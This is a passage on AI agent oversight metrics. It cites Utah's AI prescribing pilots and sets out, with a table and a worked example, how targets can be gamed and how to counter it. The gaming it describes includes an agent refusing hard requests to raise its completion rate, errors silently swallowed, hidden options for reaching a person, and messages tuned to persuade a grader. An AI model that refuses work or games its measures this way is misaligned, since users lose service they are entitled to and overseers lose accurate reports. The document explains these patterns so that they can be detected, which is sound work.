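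Utah has since kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It has approved newer pilots with different conditions. Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne creams and gels, must go through stages of 100 and 400 patients before moving to monthly checks of at least 10%, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators, not just a certain number of patients, before they reduce human oversight. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will start with lower-risk drugs and have an outside evaluator.

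### How targets distort the measures

Goodhart's law applies to all of these measures once bonuses, contracts or wider autonomy depend on them. Developers may adjust the agent in ways that improve a number without improving its work.

| Target | How to meet it without better work | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher completion rate | Refuse hard requests or label them out of scope | Divide by every request received, including refused and abandoned ones |
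| Fewer exceptions | Catch errors without logging them, or lengthen timeouts | Cause known failures and count how many the log records |
| Fewer takeovers | Hide the option to reach a person, or tell the agent to ask less | Estimate how many runs needed a person and didn't get one |
| Faster approvals | Approve without reading | Add planted mistakes to a test queue |
| Higher grader pass rate | Make the agent's messages more convincing | Compare the grader with human checks on runs that developers can't choose |

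An agent can raise its completion rate by refusing hard tasks, even if the service gets worse. The invented agent correctly completes 8,590 of 10,000 requests, or 85.9%. Suppose 1,000 of those requests are hard and the agent gets 400 of them right. If it refused all 1,000, it would correctly complete 8,190 of the remaining 9,000, and its rate would rise to 91%, but 400 fewer customers would get the right result. Dividing by all 10,000 requests, including the refused ones, gives 81.9%, down from 85.9%.

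Swallowed errors are harder to spot because they leave no record. If a developer made the refund agent's software treat a failed order update as a success, the exception rate would fall even though the order still showed a refund due. The people responsible for meeting the exception target should therefore not control what the software logs. Someone else should approve changes to timeouts, retries and error handling, and the retailer should mark those changes on the control chart.

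A manager could discourage requests for help by moving the "speak to a person" button to a later screen, or by criticising employees who take over too many runs, and could easily present this as an efficiency gain. The retailer could instead set a target for the share of runs needing a person that get one. In the invented week, that share is only 21%. The agent can't raise it by staying silent when it needs help. But handing over every request would raise it to 100%, so the target also needs a limit on unnecessary takeovers.

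Pairing measures works best when the second gets worse as people game the first. Utah's agreement pairs the AI's approval rate with how often physicians agree with its decisions, so if Doctronic approved doubtful renewals to raise its approval rate, physician agreement should fall. This works only if physicians keep reviewing enough of those renewals and judge them independently.

People can game the countermeasures too. If a retailer penalises a team for complaints, the team may make the complaint form longer instead of improving refunds. Random audits are harder to manipulate, as long as the auditors don't report to the team that has to meet the target.
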